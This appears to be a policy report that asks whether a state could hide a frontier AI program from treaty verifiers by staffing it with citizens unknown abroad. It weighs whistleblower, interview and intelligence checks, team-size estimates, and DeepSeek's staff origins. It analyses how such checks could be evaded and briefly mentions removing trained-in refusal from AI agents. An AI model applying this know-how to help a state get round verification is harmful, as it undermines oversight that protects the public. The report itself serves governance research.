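# Could a state staff a secret frontier AI program from its own citizens?

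## What the question asks, and why treaty verifiers look at people

A frontier model is an AI model about as capable as the best in the world at the time. As these models have grown more powerful, AI governance researchers have begun to work out how states could agree to limit them and how each state could check that the others comply. The limits under discussion include a cap on the computing power used to build a single model, mandatory safety tests before release, and a ban on some kinds of AI research. Checking compliance is called verification, a term also used in nuclear and chemical arms control.

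No states have yet signed a treaty of this kind. The accord that President Trump announced in September 2026 with the heads of six AI companies is a voluntary pledge by firms and has no legal force, as Nautilus noted in *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*. Draft treaties exist, however. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) has articles on prohibited research, monitoring of new AI chips and whistleblowers, and it expects every party to keep gathering intelligence about the others for its own security.

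RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* treats secret cheating on such a treaty as part of a repeated game between rival states racing toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. In every round, each state complies, races openly or defects covertly. Fear of catastrophe deters some cheating, because the cheating state shares the danger it creates. But deterring a state that cheats to reach AGI first requires a way to detect the cheating. Even detection deters less once AGI looks close, because little time remains for punishment.

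A covert program is a state-directed effort to build a frontier model, hidden from other governments and, in this report, in breach of an agreement. It needs chips, electricity, buildings, and people who know how to do the work. Foreign monitors might recognize those people, notice that they have left their jobs, or hear from one who has had second thoughts. Much of this becomes harder if the state can staff the program with citizens unknown abroad. This report asks whether any state could do that.

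### The work and the people who do it

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, lists four inputs to AI development: people, data, algorithms and compute (AI chips and the processing power they supply). The work falls into phases. In pre-training, developers run a very large body of text and other data through the model, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until it predicts that material well. In post-training, they train the model further on worked examples, human judgments and problems that software can score, so that it follows instructions and reasons its way through a task.

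Each phase has its own specialists. Some staff gather and clean data. Researchers test designs on small models and decide which ones to try at full scale. Other engineers keep the full-scale run going, and they may be the hardest to find for a secret program. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines large-scale use of compute as thousands of AI chips working for several months. In that time, chips fail, connections drop and software stalls. Engineers must split the calculation across the chips, keep the chips synchronized, save progress at intervals and restart the job when something breaks. Anyone can learn the principles from papers, but practice at this scale requires access to thousands of chips, which few organizations have. Large-run experience (having worked on such a run) is therefore scarcer than a good degree in machine learning.

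Beyond this core, Baker and colleagues list others who would know something about a hidden computing cluster: the officials who ordered it, the crews who built and maintain the data center, the suppliers of chips and power equipment, and the finance, procurement and legal staff who handled the paperwork. Most of these people need no knowledge of AI, and a state can find them in its construction firms and ministries. The researchers and engineers are the scarce group, and a large project typically has some hundreds of them.

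### Three ways of checking through people

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle be enough on its own. Three depend on hardware: security features inside AI chips, taps on the data traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are personnel-based, meaning they check compliance through people, using whistleblower programs, interviews and intelligence work. They rely on the difficulty of getting a large group to collude without anyone talking. Their great advantage is that they could start soon. Baker and colleagues think a cheat could probably get around the hardware layers until engineers make substantial progress on them, whereas a whistleblower program needs no new technology. People can also expose tampering with the chips, because a state has to employ somebody to do it.

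A whistleblower program invites staff to report violations and tries to make reporting safe. Baker and colleagues consider that a state might block reports as well as punish the people who send them. Encrypted internet channels are little help to an employee who works under a camera or on a computer that the state has compromised. They propose requiring the state to regularly send relevant employees to a building secured by the verifier (the foreign government or international body doing the checking). Everyone stays for the same length of time, so that a long visit doesn't reveal who reported a violation. Inside, each employee reads what the employer has declared about that employee's work and can tell the verifier whether it is true.

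A whistleblower program can offer rewards and protection. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, cite the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which paid $83 million to three people who had exposed Merrill Lynch's misuse of customer funds. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest guarantees of asylum. Such guarantees are worth less in a state with exit control, where citizens need official approval to go abroad or the authorities can forbid them to leave. The 2025 draft treaty relies instead on the possibility that people inside a secret project will be afraid of what they are building.

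Interviews can catch people who don't want to talk, because the interviewer may notice a slip or two accounts that conflict. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) cites the Chemical Weapons Convention, which explicitly gives inspectors the right to interview a facility's personnel. The paper proposes also interviewing people close to the researchers, and funding research into lie detection. Baker and colleagues agree that better lie detection might make interviews fairly robust, but they decline to recommend it because governments could abuse it.

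National intelligence activities, the last of the three, include human sources, intercepted communications and hacking, and need no consent from the state under suspicion. There is a good precedent in the nuclear field, where the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national agencies rather than through its own work. As Harack and colleagues explain, though, a government may keep such a discovery to itself, because publishing the evidence could reveal how it was obtained.

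Baker and colleagues write that personnel-based verification is cheap and simple, but that "its reliability is unclear." Whistleblower programs depend on the number and loyalty of the accomplices, and interviews depend on how well the accomplices lie. A state could confine the violation to a small group of vetted people under surveillance. The researchers concede that with enough loyalty, and enough secrecy between parts of the project, perhaps every accomplice would lie. AI tools that take over engineering work could shrink the group further. The paper is a RAND working paper that had not gone through formal peer review, and it draws on a literature review and eighteen expert interviews. Its conclusions are informed opinion, and nobody has yet tested these mechanisms against a state that was hiding an AI project.

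### The verifier has to know whom to ask

Other writers sound more certain, in both directions. Scher and Thiergart call whistleblower programs and interviews "likely to be effective", even against determined, well-funded governments, and think that states could have them working in under a year. But the precedents they and others rely on come from places where a staff list already existed. Merrill Lynch had a payroll, and a chemical plant that a state has declared to inspectors has a known workforce, whereas a covert program has neither.

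Baker and colleagues consider in a footnote how a verifier would know that the state had sent the right employees to the secure building. The verifier could look up the employees' publications and social media, test whether they know what their job requires, and compare the size of the group with what is normal for such work. If the state sent only some of the staff, or impostors, a member of the group could report the deception. These checks make sense for a declared laboratory, where colleagues notice who is missing, but they do much less to reveal a second team in another city whose members have never worked at the laboratory and appear in none of its records.

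Harack and colleagues treat this as close to decisive, and call the monitoring of relevant people "likely infeasible." The state can keep the forbidden work away from everyone who takes part in the interviews or the whistleblower program, or give it only to people whose loyalty it trusts, and it cannot easily prove that it has done neither. Counting all of the world's most advanced AI chips is easy compared with counting everyone who might know a secret, which is extremely difficult. Harack and colleagues conclude that whistleblower systems can help in open settings, such as academic research in open societies, but not with secret government projects. Their disagreement with Scher and Thiergart is narrower than it looks, because Scher and Thiergart mostly rate how soon a program could begin and how well it has worked elsewhere, while Harack and colleagues mostly ask whether a state that freely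 assigns its own staff could evade it. Harack and colleagues have the better argument about evasion, at least where the verifier starts without names.

Some verification methods can work without a list of names. An insider the verifier has never heard of can come forward through an anonymous channel, and an intelligence agency can start with a suspicious building or a purchase of chips and trace the people involved. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* also mentions financial traces of hiring, and sting operations in which agents pose as recruiters for an illegal project. But names still matter at nearly every step, because the verifier has to judge whether an unknown informant is genuine, and an agency has to choose whom to approach, whose messages to read and which researchers to tempt with a false offer.

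A verifier could realistically list the people in a small field. One academic told Baker and colleagues that perhaps a handful of American groups do very good offensive research on hardware security, that they know each other, and that the whole US field has 100 to 200 people, including graduate students. Another estimated that Europe has 200 or more serious researchers. Baker and colleagues infer that a verifier might be able to identify most of the leading people and give each of them a chance to report. Machine learning is a far larger field, so its members are much harder to list.

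### Home-trained is not the same as unknown

How complete a list the verifier can draw up depends on researchers' public footprints, the traces from which a foreigner can identify them. Scientific papers are the richest source, because they give a name, an employer and co-authors, and a series of them shows what a person is good at. Public code repositories record who wrote what and when. Professional profiles list job titles and dates, and conference programs show who traveled to speak. Former colleagues abroad are also part of the footprint, though a less tidy one. They can say who was good at the work, and they may notice when an old friend stops answering.

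Some specialists leave fewer of these traces than others. Baker and colleagues could count the contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemini because the companies published their names. But the GPT-4 paper thanks Microsoft's cloud division for help with infrastructure, apparently without naming the staff who provided it, and such lists probably omit data-center and supplier staff altogether. Engineers who keep large training runs going may therefore be harder to identify from abroad than researchers who publish new methods, although a covert program would want both.

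The national talent pool is all of a state's citizens who have the skills to help build a frontier model, wherever they trained. A home-trained researcher has never studied or worked outside the home country, while a returnee has studied or worked abroad and come back. Either may be known or unknown to foreigners. A home-trained researcher may have published twenty papers in English, each with a university address, that a foreign analyst could find in an afternoon. A returnee who took a one-year degree abroad and then joined a company that publishes nothing may have left little trace beyond an entry in a graduation list and a few classmates who remember the name. Returnees are more likely to be known because they have teachers and colleagues abroad, but figures on where researchers studied are only indirect evidence of how many of them are unknown to foreigners.

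### Three tests

China, the United States, the Gulf states and smaller AI powers would all have to pass the same three tests to staff a covert program from their own citizens, as did the states that ran secret weapons programs in the past.

1. **Enough capable nationals.** The national talent pool must be large enough to staff the program, with the right mix of skills, including some people with large-run experience.
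2. **Nationals unknown abroad.** Enough of those people must have so thin a public footprint that foreign monitors could not have put them on a list beforehand.
3. **Gathering them unnoticed.** The state must be able to bring them together and keep them quiet without other governments noticing. The second test bears on this one, because a person whom nobody was watching can change jobs without causing remark, but a whole team of strangers can still leak.

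A state can pass the first test and fail the second. Suppose a state has 900 citizens with the necessary skills and its program needs 300, so it easily passes the first test. But its scientists have always published in English, its companies encourage staff to put code online, and most of its engineers keep professional profiles, so foreign analysts can name 820 of the 900. Only 80 of the 300 posts can go to unknown people. The other 220 would have to go to people the analysts can name, more than a quarter of that group. The state therefore fails the second test, and it would face the third with those 220 researchers missing from public view.

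A state ten times the size, with the same publication habits, would have 9,000 capable citizens, of whom foreigners could name 8,200. That would leave 800 unknown people for the same 300 posts. The second test depends on the number of unknown people rather than their share, so a large country can be very open about its research and still pass. Its margin could be smaller than it appears, though, if most of the 800 were recent graduates who had never worked on a large training run.

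## How many people it takes to build a frontier model

AI companies seldom publish staffing plans, but many list contributors at the end of the technical paper on a new model. Baker and colleagues counted the names in three of these lists. OpenAI credited 287 people for GPT-4, 85 of them as core contributors. Meta credited 529 for Llama 3 (222 core), and Google credited 1,254 for Gemini (712 core). All three models are now old (OpenAI published its GPT-4 paper in March 2023), so the counts are a historical baseline.

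### What a contributor list counts

Baker and colleagues caution that companies define "contributor" differently. Meta's definition is the most exact. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Grattafiori, Dubey and colleagues, 2024) defines a core contributor as anyone who worked on Llama 3 for at least two thirds of the project's length, and a contributor as anyone who worked on it for at least a fifth.

The 222 core contributors worked on Llama 3 for between two thirds and all of the project, and the other 307 for between a fifth and two thirds. So on average, between about 210 and 430 of the 529 were working on it at any one time. Meta does not specify how much of their working week they spent on it.

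OpenAI's list is broader in that the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) also credits some 35 people who did not help build the model, under communications, legal work, contracts and finance, and launch and product operations. A secret program has nothing to launch and could do without nearly all of them, leaving about 250 people. But it would probably need more than the ten security and privacy engineers OpenAI names.

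Other lists include people who have left. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese lab, marks them with an asterisk (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *DeepSeek-V4*), and its papers list business and compliance staff under a separate heading. Lists can also make a team look bigger than it is, because someone who does several jobs may be named several times. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a paper on a family of open-source language models, credits 11 people with preparing data for pre-training, 17 for a middle stage and 30 for post-training. These 58 entries cover only 35 people, seven of whom worked on all three stages.

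Omissions, however, make the lists undercount the people involved. Baker and colleagues think that, besides data-center and supplier staff, the lists probably leave out some of the developer's own employees, such as product teams.

Counts for newer models vary widely. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* lists 470 contributors for OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, 199 for DeepSeek-V3, 177 for Alibaba's Qwen3 and 168 for Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The acknowledgments in *Gemini 2.5* (2025) refer to more than 3,000 people across Google, including operations staff.

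The counts of 168 and 3,000 overstate the difference in skilled work, because Google counted everyone from basic research to security and employs large teams for each. Labs that follow can also skip work that the leaders had to do. David Luan, who led research and engineering at OpenAI when it built GPT-2 and GPT-3 and later ran Amazon's AGI lab, argues that each change in training methods gives newcomers an opening, because the leaders are still tied to their old methods. He thinks DeepSeek was able to surprise the world with a reasoning model because it went straight to the new method and skipped some of the steps in between. A covert program that copied published methods could do the same, and might need a team closer in size to the Chinese ones than to Google's.

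### Estimates from 150 people to tens of millions

The lists show how many people particular companies used. Estimates of how many people in the world could do the work vary much more.

Luan gives the smallest estimate. In *Amazon is betting on agents to win the AI race* (Heath, 2025), he said the number of people he would trust "with a giant dollar amount of compute" to plan and train an entire frontier model was "probably sub 150." He thought another 500 or so would be extremely valuable to a project that already had enough of those 150, and he put the whole group at fewer than 1,000.

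Luan gave no list of names and no method, so this is an informed guess. He was well placed to make it, having hired for three leading AI teams, but he also had a stake in it. Earlier in the interview he had defended the enormous pay of top researchers on the ground that there are so few of them. (He has since left Amazon, according to CRN's *Amazon AI Lab Head, Nova Act Creator And Former OpenAI Exec Departs*.)

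The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence, reached a much higher figure. Its paper *An International Agreement* proposes that states interview researchers and keep track of their jobs, so MIRI estimated how many people they would need to monitor. It added up the contributors to six models: GPT-5, Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3, Kimi K2 and Gemini 1.5, which alone had 1,135. The total was 2,708. MIRI raised its estimate to about 5,000 technical staff at the top companies because Anthropic and xAI do not publish enough detail to be counted and other companies may also employ capable people.

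That sum is rough because it combines models from different years and some of the lists include people who are not technical. It may also be too low by now. Replacing the 1,135 people behind Gemini 1.5 with the 3,000 whom Google thanks for Gemini 2.5 raises the total to nearly 4,600, without counting anyone from Anthropic or xAI. An unknown part of that increase is operations staff.

MIRI also estimated the size of broader groups. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. The main chip companies employ about 900,000, which MIRI rounds to a million. Several million to tens of millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI, judging by the 8 million users of a popular site for sharing AI models and the 4.8 million students who have taken a well-known online course in machine learning. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, published in 2026, Aaron Scher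 of MIRI gives tens of thousands as a reasonable overall estimate of the number of researchers relevant to frontier AI.

These numbers differ so much because they count different groups of people. Luan counted those who could lead the whole job. The figure of 5,000 covers everyone the leading companies employ to contribute to it, and the tens of thousands also include people outside those companies whose activities a verifier might want to follow. MIRI has good reason to err on the high side, since a treaty that watched too few people would miss violations. A state planning to cheat needs only enough people to build one model and wants as few as possible, so a large global pool doesn't imply a large program. MIRI itself says in the draft treaty that the group critical to frontier development probably numbers in the hundreds, citing Luan.

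### Three kinds of staff

A covert program needs a few people with experience of large training runs, a larger group of good researchers and engineers, and data-center and chip staff. These groups differ in how long their members take to train and how easily a state can find them.

Large-run experience is a looser standard than Luan's. Meta's core team for Llama 3 had more members than the 150 people he would trust worldwide, and many of them must have learned a great deal about large runs without being able to direct one alone. The program most needs a handful of people who can. Luan explains that AI training cannot be divided up like ordinary software, where one programmer can write a word processor's save function while another designs its menus. In a frontier model, the choices made in pre-training, in post-training and in making the model run fast all shape a single set of numbers, and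 they affect each other in ways that are hard to predict. Adding people therefore helps less than it would in ordinary software, and Luan would rather have ten of the best people than a hundred middling ones.

Money alone can't produce this experience quickly, but building it takes years rather than decades. Luan says some of the best people in the field started only three or four years earlier, and that recruits from physics or quantitative finance make a difference very fast if they work alongside a few colleagues who have learned the lessons of earlier training attempts. A state with a few such veterans could therefore build up a team of its own citizens. Without them, it would have to learn from its own failed runs, each of which could tie up thousands of chips.

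Small-scale work can only partly replace large-scale work. Scher reports an analysis which found that researchers had developed about half of the technical innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with the equivalent of fewer than eight Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip of recent years. Any decent university laboratory can train people with that much hardware. But practitioners report that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and finding out which ones still work at scale takes far more chips.

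Good researchers and engineers are more numerous, though still scarcer than the size of the software industry suggests. In *How much technical talent is there?*, Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026) studied 403 consulting firms that offer machine-learning services and together employ about 3.27 million people. They estimated that about 1,100 of these employees, or one in 2,900, were capable of technical machine-learning research, with an 80 percent confidence interval from about 250 to 3,200. They scored employees' LinkedIn profiles with keyword filters and language models, and checked the scoring against 585 résumés that human reviewers had rated.

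The method probably misses people. The search was in English and relied on LinkedIn, so it may undercount firms outside the West. Its definition could also leave out competent engineers in neighboring specialties, such as those who keep machine-learning systems running, whose work a large training run depends on. When the researchers tried the method on AI companies, it found only nine machine-learning researchers among Anthropic's 2,000 employees. They call that number implausibly low and attribute it to settings tuned to consulting firms and the lack of individual résumé assessments for that company. The estimate is better evidence that strong engineers are a small share of a large industry than of exactly how many there are.

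Schons and colleagues also gave eight firms three days to write code that makes an AI model forget selected data in stages. Three firms scored above 90 percent, and two more earned a conditional recommendation. Even the most competent firms preferred to have a senior researcher from outside set the direction. If that holds more generally, a state could fill most of its posts with capable engineers who had never worked at an AI lab, as long as it had the few people needed to direct them.

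Data-center and chip staff are the largest group and the easiest to replace. Model papers give no count of them. MIRI's figure of a million chip-company employees doesn't show how many people one program needs, because it covers whole companies, including Samsung and Intel. The draft treaty itself suggests that only a few thousand of them may be crucial researchers. A state that already had its chips would need electricians, cooling specialists, and technicians to install servers and replace failed parts, but not chipmakers. Any country with a data-center industry already employs such people.

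People who have worked on large training runs are therefore the scarce group. A shortage of good engineers would slow a program down, but a state without any of these people may not know why its model is failing.

### What AI agents change

All of these counts come from projects in which people did most of the work. That is changing with AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks, such as writing and testing software, with little supervision. *An International Agreement* noted that by 2025 some large technology companies were claiming that AI wrote a substantial fraction of their code.

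In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher writes that the leading companies are working to automate their own engineers' and researchers' work, though humans remain important. Citing 2026 publications by senior figures at Anthropic and OpenAI, he expects the balance to shift substantially toward AI within several years. He thinks AI systems will probably do a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time a treaty takes effect. The companies have a commercial interest in this forecast, and Scher gives no measurement of how many staff an agent replaces.

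In an early test, Schons and colleagues gave their three-day trial to agents running on GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, two leading models of mid-2025. Every run scored between 30 and 40 percent, below the pass mark of 50. The agents usually wrote a reasonable program but did not finish the experiment. Developers have since released much stronger agents, so these scores reflect only what agents could do in the summer of 2025.

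Routine engineering is the most exposed to automation, so the middle group would shrink first. Baker and colleagues expect that even if AI engineering were fully automated, an organization would still need some people, including leaders, crews to build and maintain data centers, and perhaps people to oversee the AI. If agents took over only the routine work, a program could manage with fewer people but would still depend on the ones who are hardest to find. Tests of coding skill don't establish whether agents could also diagnose a failing run. If they could, a state with no experienced people might still be able to build a frontier model.

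It is also unclear whether agents would speed up a program as much as they would shrink its staff. Researchers disagree about how far computing power, rather than labor, limits AI progress, and Scher notes that the public evidence does not settle the matter. If chips are the limit, a thousand extra agents would spend most of their time waiting to run experiments. They would still reduce the number of people who know about the program, which may matter more than speed to a state trying to keep it secret.

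AI agents could also expose a secret program. Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could require developers to train AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. A state could remove that training from its own copies, but any of the people it used to do this could inform on the program. However, Scher points out that AI systems are trivially easy to copy and much harder to detect than human researchers.

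### Low, middle and high headcounts

The evidence supports three planning figures for the researchers and engineers at work on a covert program at one time.

The low estimate is 100 people, close to GPT-4's core of 85. This is for a program that follows published methods, has experienced leaders from the start and gives much of its routine engineering to AI agents.

The middle figure is 300. That is slightly more than the roughly 250 people on GPT-4's contributor list, excluding business staff, and within the range of 210 to 430 people working on Llama 3 at any one time. The contributor lists for DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2 are shorter, so 300 allows for a less experienced team than those models had.

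The high figure is 1,000, somewhat below the count for Gemini 1.5. It would fit a state that wanted to develop its own new methods or had to make up for weaker engineers with larger numbers. If Luan is right, the extra people would bring diminishing returns, and a state worried about leaks would have a strong reason to stay well below 1,000.

No source gives the share of a team that must have experience with large training runs. The table assumes one in ten, a judgment based on Luan's view that a few veterans can bring along many newcomers.

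| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with large-run experience | 10 | 30 | 100 |
| Other researchers and engineers | 90 | 270 | 900 |
| Total | 100 | 300 | 1,000 |

Besides the people who build the model, a secret program would need data-center and chip staff, guards and officials. Turnover would also increase the number of people who know about the program, since those who leave would still know. Meta credited at least 100 more people with Llama 3 than were working on it at a typical moment.

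## DeepSeek, a leading lab staffed mostly at home

DeepSeek is close in size to the middle estimate of 300 researchers and engineers for a covert program. Liang Wenfeng founded the company in 2023 inside his hedge fund in Hangzhou. It became famous in January 2025 with R1, a step-by-step reasoning model that DeepSeek said matched OpenAI's o1. Perfil's *DeepSeek planea duplicar el tamaño de todos sus departamentos tras nueva financiación* noted that the company doesn't disclose its headcount. Global Times' *DeepSeek hires 150 engineers as AI race shifts to systems, application* cited Chinese press figures of about 150 people on the core team in early 2025 and more than 300 on the whole staff by the release of V4 in April 2026.

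DeepSeek names the people who work on its models, so outsiders can look into where they came from. Amy Zegart, a senior fellow at Stanford's Hoover Institution, and Emerson Johnston, then a master's student at Stanford, have done this twice.

### How the two studies traced careers

For *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) collected 223 different names from the author lists of five papers that DeepSeek published between January 2024 and January 2025. They looked up each name in OpenAlex, an open catalog of scientific literature. Its software groups papers that appear to be by one person into a profile, together with the institutions that the person gave on those papers. Zegart and Johnston then used scripts to put each person's institutions in date order. Someone who published from a university in Beijing, then from one in California,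 then from Beijing again would count as having gone to the United States and returned.

In this method, an affiliation is any institution in a person's profile, such as a university where they studied, an employer, or the host of a short visit. A stay abroad that led to no publication adds no affiliation, even if the person earned a degree there.

Zegart and Johnston could review 211 of the 223 authors, and OpenAlex listed institutions for 201 of those. Zegart and Johnston took the other ten to be junior staff because they had published an average of only 4.4 papers each.

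The author lists also include people who are not researchers. The paper on DeepSeek's V3 model lists 197 authors, of whom 148 worked in research and engineering, 30 labeled data, 17 worked on business and compliance, and two had mixed roles. About a quarter are therefore people who may have no skill in building models, and neither study separates their careers from the engineers' in its main results.

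The Hoover Institution published the second study, Johnston and Zegart's *Update: DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition*, in June 2026. It adds the papers on V3.2 (December 2025) and V4. The number of authors rose to 356, although the researchers had tightened their rule for whom to include. They found affiliations for 271 of the 356.

| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5 | 7 |
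| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Of these, never affiliated outside China | 111 (55.2%) | 145 (53.5%) |
| Of these, ever affiliated in the US | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |
| Key Team (authors of every paper) | 31 | 31 |
| Key Team members never affiliated outside China | 14 of 28 with known affiliations | 10 of 31 |
| Median citations, all authors | 249 | 681 |
| Average citations, authors with a US affiliation | 2,168 | 4,108 |

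More than half of the authors with known careers had never held an affiliation outside China, and that share hardly changed as the company grew. In 2025, 31 of the 49 authors with a US affiliation had spent only one year in the United States, and nine had spent five years or more. By 2026, 13 had spent five years or more, and most of them had gone back to China. A longer stay did not make a researcher noticeably more likely to remain in the United States.

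Zegart and Johnston call the 31 authors who worked on every paper the Key Team. Only ten of them have spent their whole recorded careers in China, a smaller share than among the other authors. The 80 authors with a US affiliation are the most cited group in the 2026 study.

The two Key Team figures are hard to reconcile. Anyone on all seven papers must also be on the first five, so an unchanged total of 31 suggests the same 31 people, unless the tighter rule altered the count. Yet the number with no foreign affiliation fell from 14 to ten. Four of them are unlikely to have moved abroad in fourteen months while still contributing to DeepSeek's models. More likely, OpenAlex revised its profiles. The Key Team's citation figures shifted in the same way, since the 2025 study gives a median of 501, while the update puts the previous year's median at roughly 700.

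### Degrees and affiliations

DeepSeek named 18 of the 194 people on the R1 paper as core contributors. The Economist reported that none of them held a degree from outside China, but Zegart and Johnston's 2025 study mentions foreign affiliations for at least seven.

Both can be right, because a researcher can work abroad without taking a degree there. College Towns' *Where Did the DeepSeek Team Go to University?*, a blog post based on a search for the team's public profiles, includes Zijun Liu, a former R1 contributor who took a doctorate at Tsinghua University in Beijing and spent part of it as a visiting student at Stanford. Liu is home-trained if we count degrees, but the time at Stanford appears as a US career stage if we count affiliations, and makes Liu a returnee by the definition used here.

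College Towns found degrees for 12 of the 18 core contributors, and the only degree from outside mainland China was Junxiao Song's doctorate from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. The Economist's statement is true only if Hong Kong counts as China. Hong Kong is under Chinese sovereignty, but its universities teach in English and recruit many of their professors abroad, so a foreign monitor would find it easier to ask about a former student there than about one from a provincial university on the mainland.

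Some of the disagreement probably comes from mistakes in the catalog. Zegart and Johnston credit Zhenda Xie, a member of the Key Team, with eight years at the University of California, Los Angeles, and Optica, an American optics society. College Towns found an undergraduate degree from the University of Science and Technology of China, a doctorate from Tsinghua and an internship at Microsoft Research Asia in Beijing. These records look like they belong to two people with the same name. Zegart and Johnston also count Peiyi Wang, another Key Team member and an R1 core contributor, among those who went to the United States and stayed, although Wang worked on all of DeepSeek's papers.

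Daya Guo's record may contain a different kind of error. Zegart and Johnston's data show Guo moving between China, Britain and the United States, including time at Microsoft Research's British laboratory. According to College Towns, Guo earned both degrees at Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou, the doctorate through a joint program with Microsoft Research Asia. OpenAlex may have attributed work from Microsoft's Beijing laboratory to its British one.

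The list of US institutions in the 2025 study is another reason for caution. It includes the drug companies Pfizer and Amgen, Boston Children's Hospital, the copyright-license organization Creative Commons, and ORCID, which issues identification numbers to researchers. A few AI engineers may once have worked in medicine, but papers routinely carry ORCID numbers and Creative Commons licenses, and software could easily have mistaken either for an employer. Chinese names make errors more likely, because many different names look identical in Latin letters, and DeepSeek's papers give some authors only as initials and a surname, such as Z.F. Wu.

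If the catalog merges two people, the combined profile has more institutions and citations than either person should have, so a home-trained engineer can look like a distinguished returnee. Some of the high citation average among the 80 US-affiliated authors may therefore be an artifact, and the true number of authors who never worked abroad may be higher than 145. The opposite error is also possible, because OpenAlex would miss a one-year master's degree in London or Singapore that produced no paper. Nobody has checked the profiles against a full set of résumés, so the 53.5 percent is a rough figure. The Economist's claim rests on résumés, which are better evidence of where people studied, but it covers only 18 people, and College Towns found no degree information for six of them.

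### Could the company have done it without returnees?

Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* attributes DeepSeek's success to a team "entirely educated in China" and says that people who never left the country are building China's frontier AI. In an interview that College Towns quotes, Liang said that the team behind the V2 model of May 2024 included no one who had come back from overseas and that "they are all local."

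Liang's claim, taken literally, goes too far. Every member of the Key Team worked on V2, including Song, who has a Hong Kong doctorate. College Towns also found two people with foreign doctorates who coauthored a DeepSeek paper on image understanding: Zizheng Pan, from Monash University in Australia, and Xingchao Liu, from the University of Texas at Austin. But the claim is closer to the truth than the raw affiliation data suggest, and College Towns found that most of the team's doctoral supervisors had also trained in China.

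Johnston and Zegart sometimes lean the other way. They call the US-affiliated authors the most accomplished group and write that they carry methods and credentials from the American research system. If so, a lab that excluded returnees would lose some of its best people. The Key Team has also traveled more than the other authors, which suggests the same.

This evidence may be weak. Citations measure influence on other academics, which is a poor guide to whether someone can fix a failing training run. The Hoover Institution update acknowledges that citations also rose across the whole company after other researchers took up DeepSeek's 2025 work. Most of the US stays in the 2025 study lasted a year, and the stays were spread over 65 institutions, few of which train large models. A stay may have improved a researcher's English and contacts without teaching anything about running thousands of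 chips, which the engineers who can do it probably learned at DeepSeek.

The evidence therefore suggests that Chinese universities can supply most of a frontier lab's staff, including many of its leading researchers. It is less certain that they could supply all of them, because DeepSeek's author lists don't show who designed V3 or kept its training running, and a few returnees in those jobs could matter more than a hundred in other jobs. Several home-trained staff had also spent time at Microsoft Research Asia in Beijing, where they could learn from an American company without going abroad.

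A state that wanted to hide a program could also hire citizens who have returned from abroad, though foreigners are more likely to know them than those who never left.

### Hiring graduates and training them

Liang told the same interviewer that the field's very best people might all be working abroad, and that DeepSeek could perhaps train its own. According to an industry analysis quoted by College Towns, DeepSeek holds regular recruiting events at Peking University and Zhejiang University, defines jobs loosely, and allegedly offers promising candidates salaries of more than $1.3 million.

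In June 2026 DeepSeek announced that it wanted to at least double every department. Xu (2026), in *DeepSeek on hiring spree*, reported that it was looking for both newcomers and established AI talent. The advertisement for one engineering job on its agent software asked for strong technical ability and set no minimum work experience, according to the Taiwanese news report *下一代AI人才需求是什麼？* (聯合新聞網). The same report quotes Cui Tianyi, who heads the agent software team, as saying the company has no rule against hiring foreigners as long as they know Chinese.

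Zegart and Johnston dispute the popular idea that DeepSeek succeeded with novices. In their 2025 data, the median DeepSeek author had 249 citations and the median Key Team member 501, compared with 338 for the 265 people credited on OpenAI's o1 system card. Both sets of figures come from OpenAlex, a catalog whose errors may have inflated DeepSeek's numbers. A recent doctoral graduate can have several hundred citations, so these counts are compatible with a young staff. DeepSeek seems to have hired people who were young and new to industry but already had a research record.

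By September the company wanted more experienced recruits. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Unicorn DeepSeek Is on the Hunt for 150 Engineers* reported that the new openings were mainly for people with two to ten years of industry experience, and Global Times reported that none were in AI research. Cui explained in a post that everything in computing, including machines, data and training tasks, becomes much more complex at large scale. That fits David Luan's view that newcomers learn quickly beside a few veterans. DeepSeek had such veterans by 2026, but as it grew it still needed experienced engineers whom it could not find at a campus recruiting event.

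In late October, TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly ramps up hiring as it maps out new growth plans* (2026) relayed a Chinese report that the team was still growing rapidly.

### DeepSeek against the three tests

If the Chinese government asked DeepSeek to staff a covert program, the company could fill the middle estimate almost by itself. TechNode's *DeepSeek V4 report shows multiple R&D staff departures* (2026) reported that the V4 paper alone lists nearly 300 people in research and engineering. DeepSeek also has experience with large training runs. It reported that V3's final training run took 2.788 million hours of chip time, or about two months of continuous work for 2,000 chips, and never had to go back to an earlier saved state. That total excludes the experiments before the final run.

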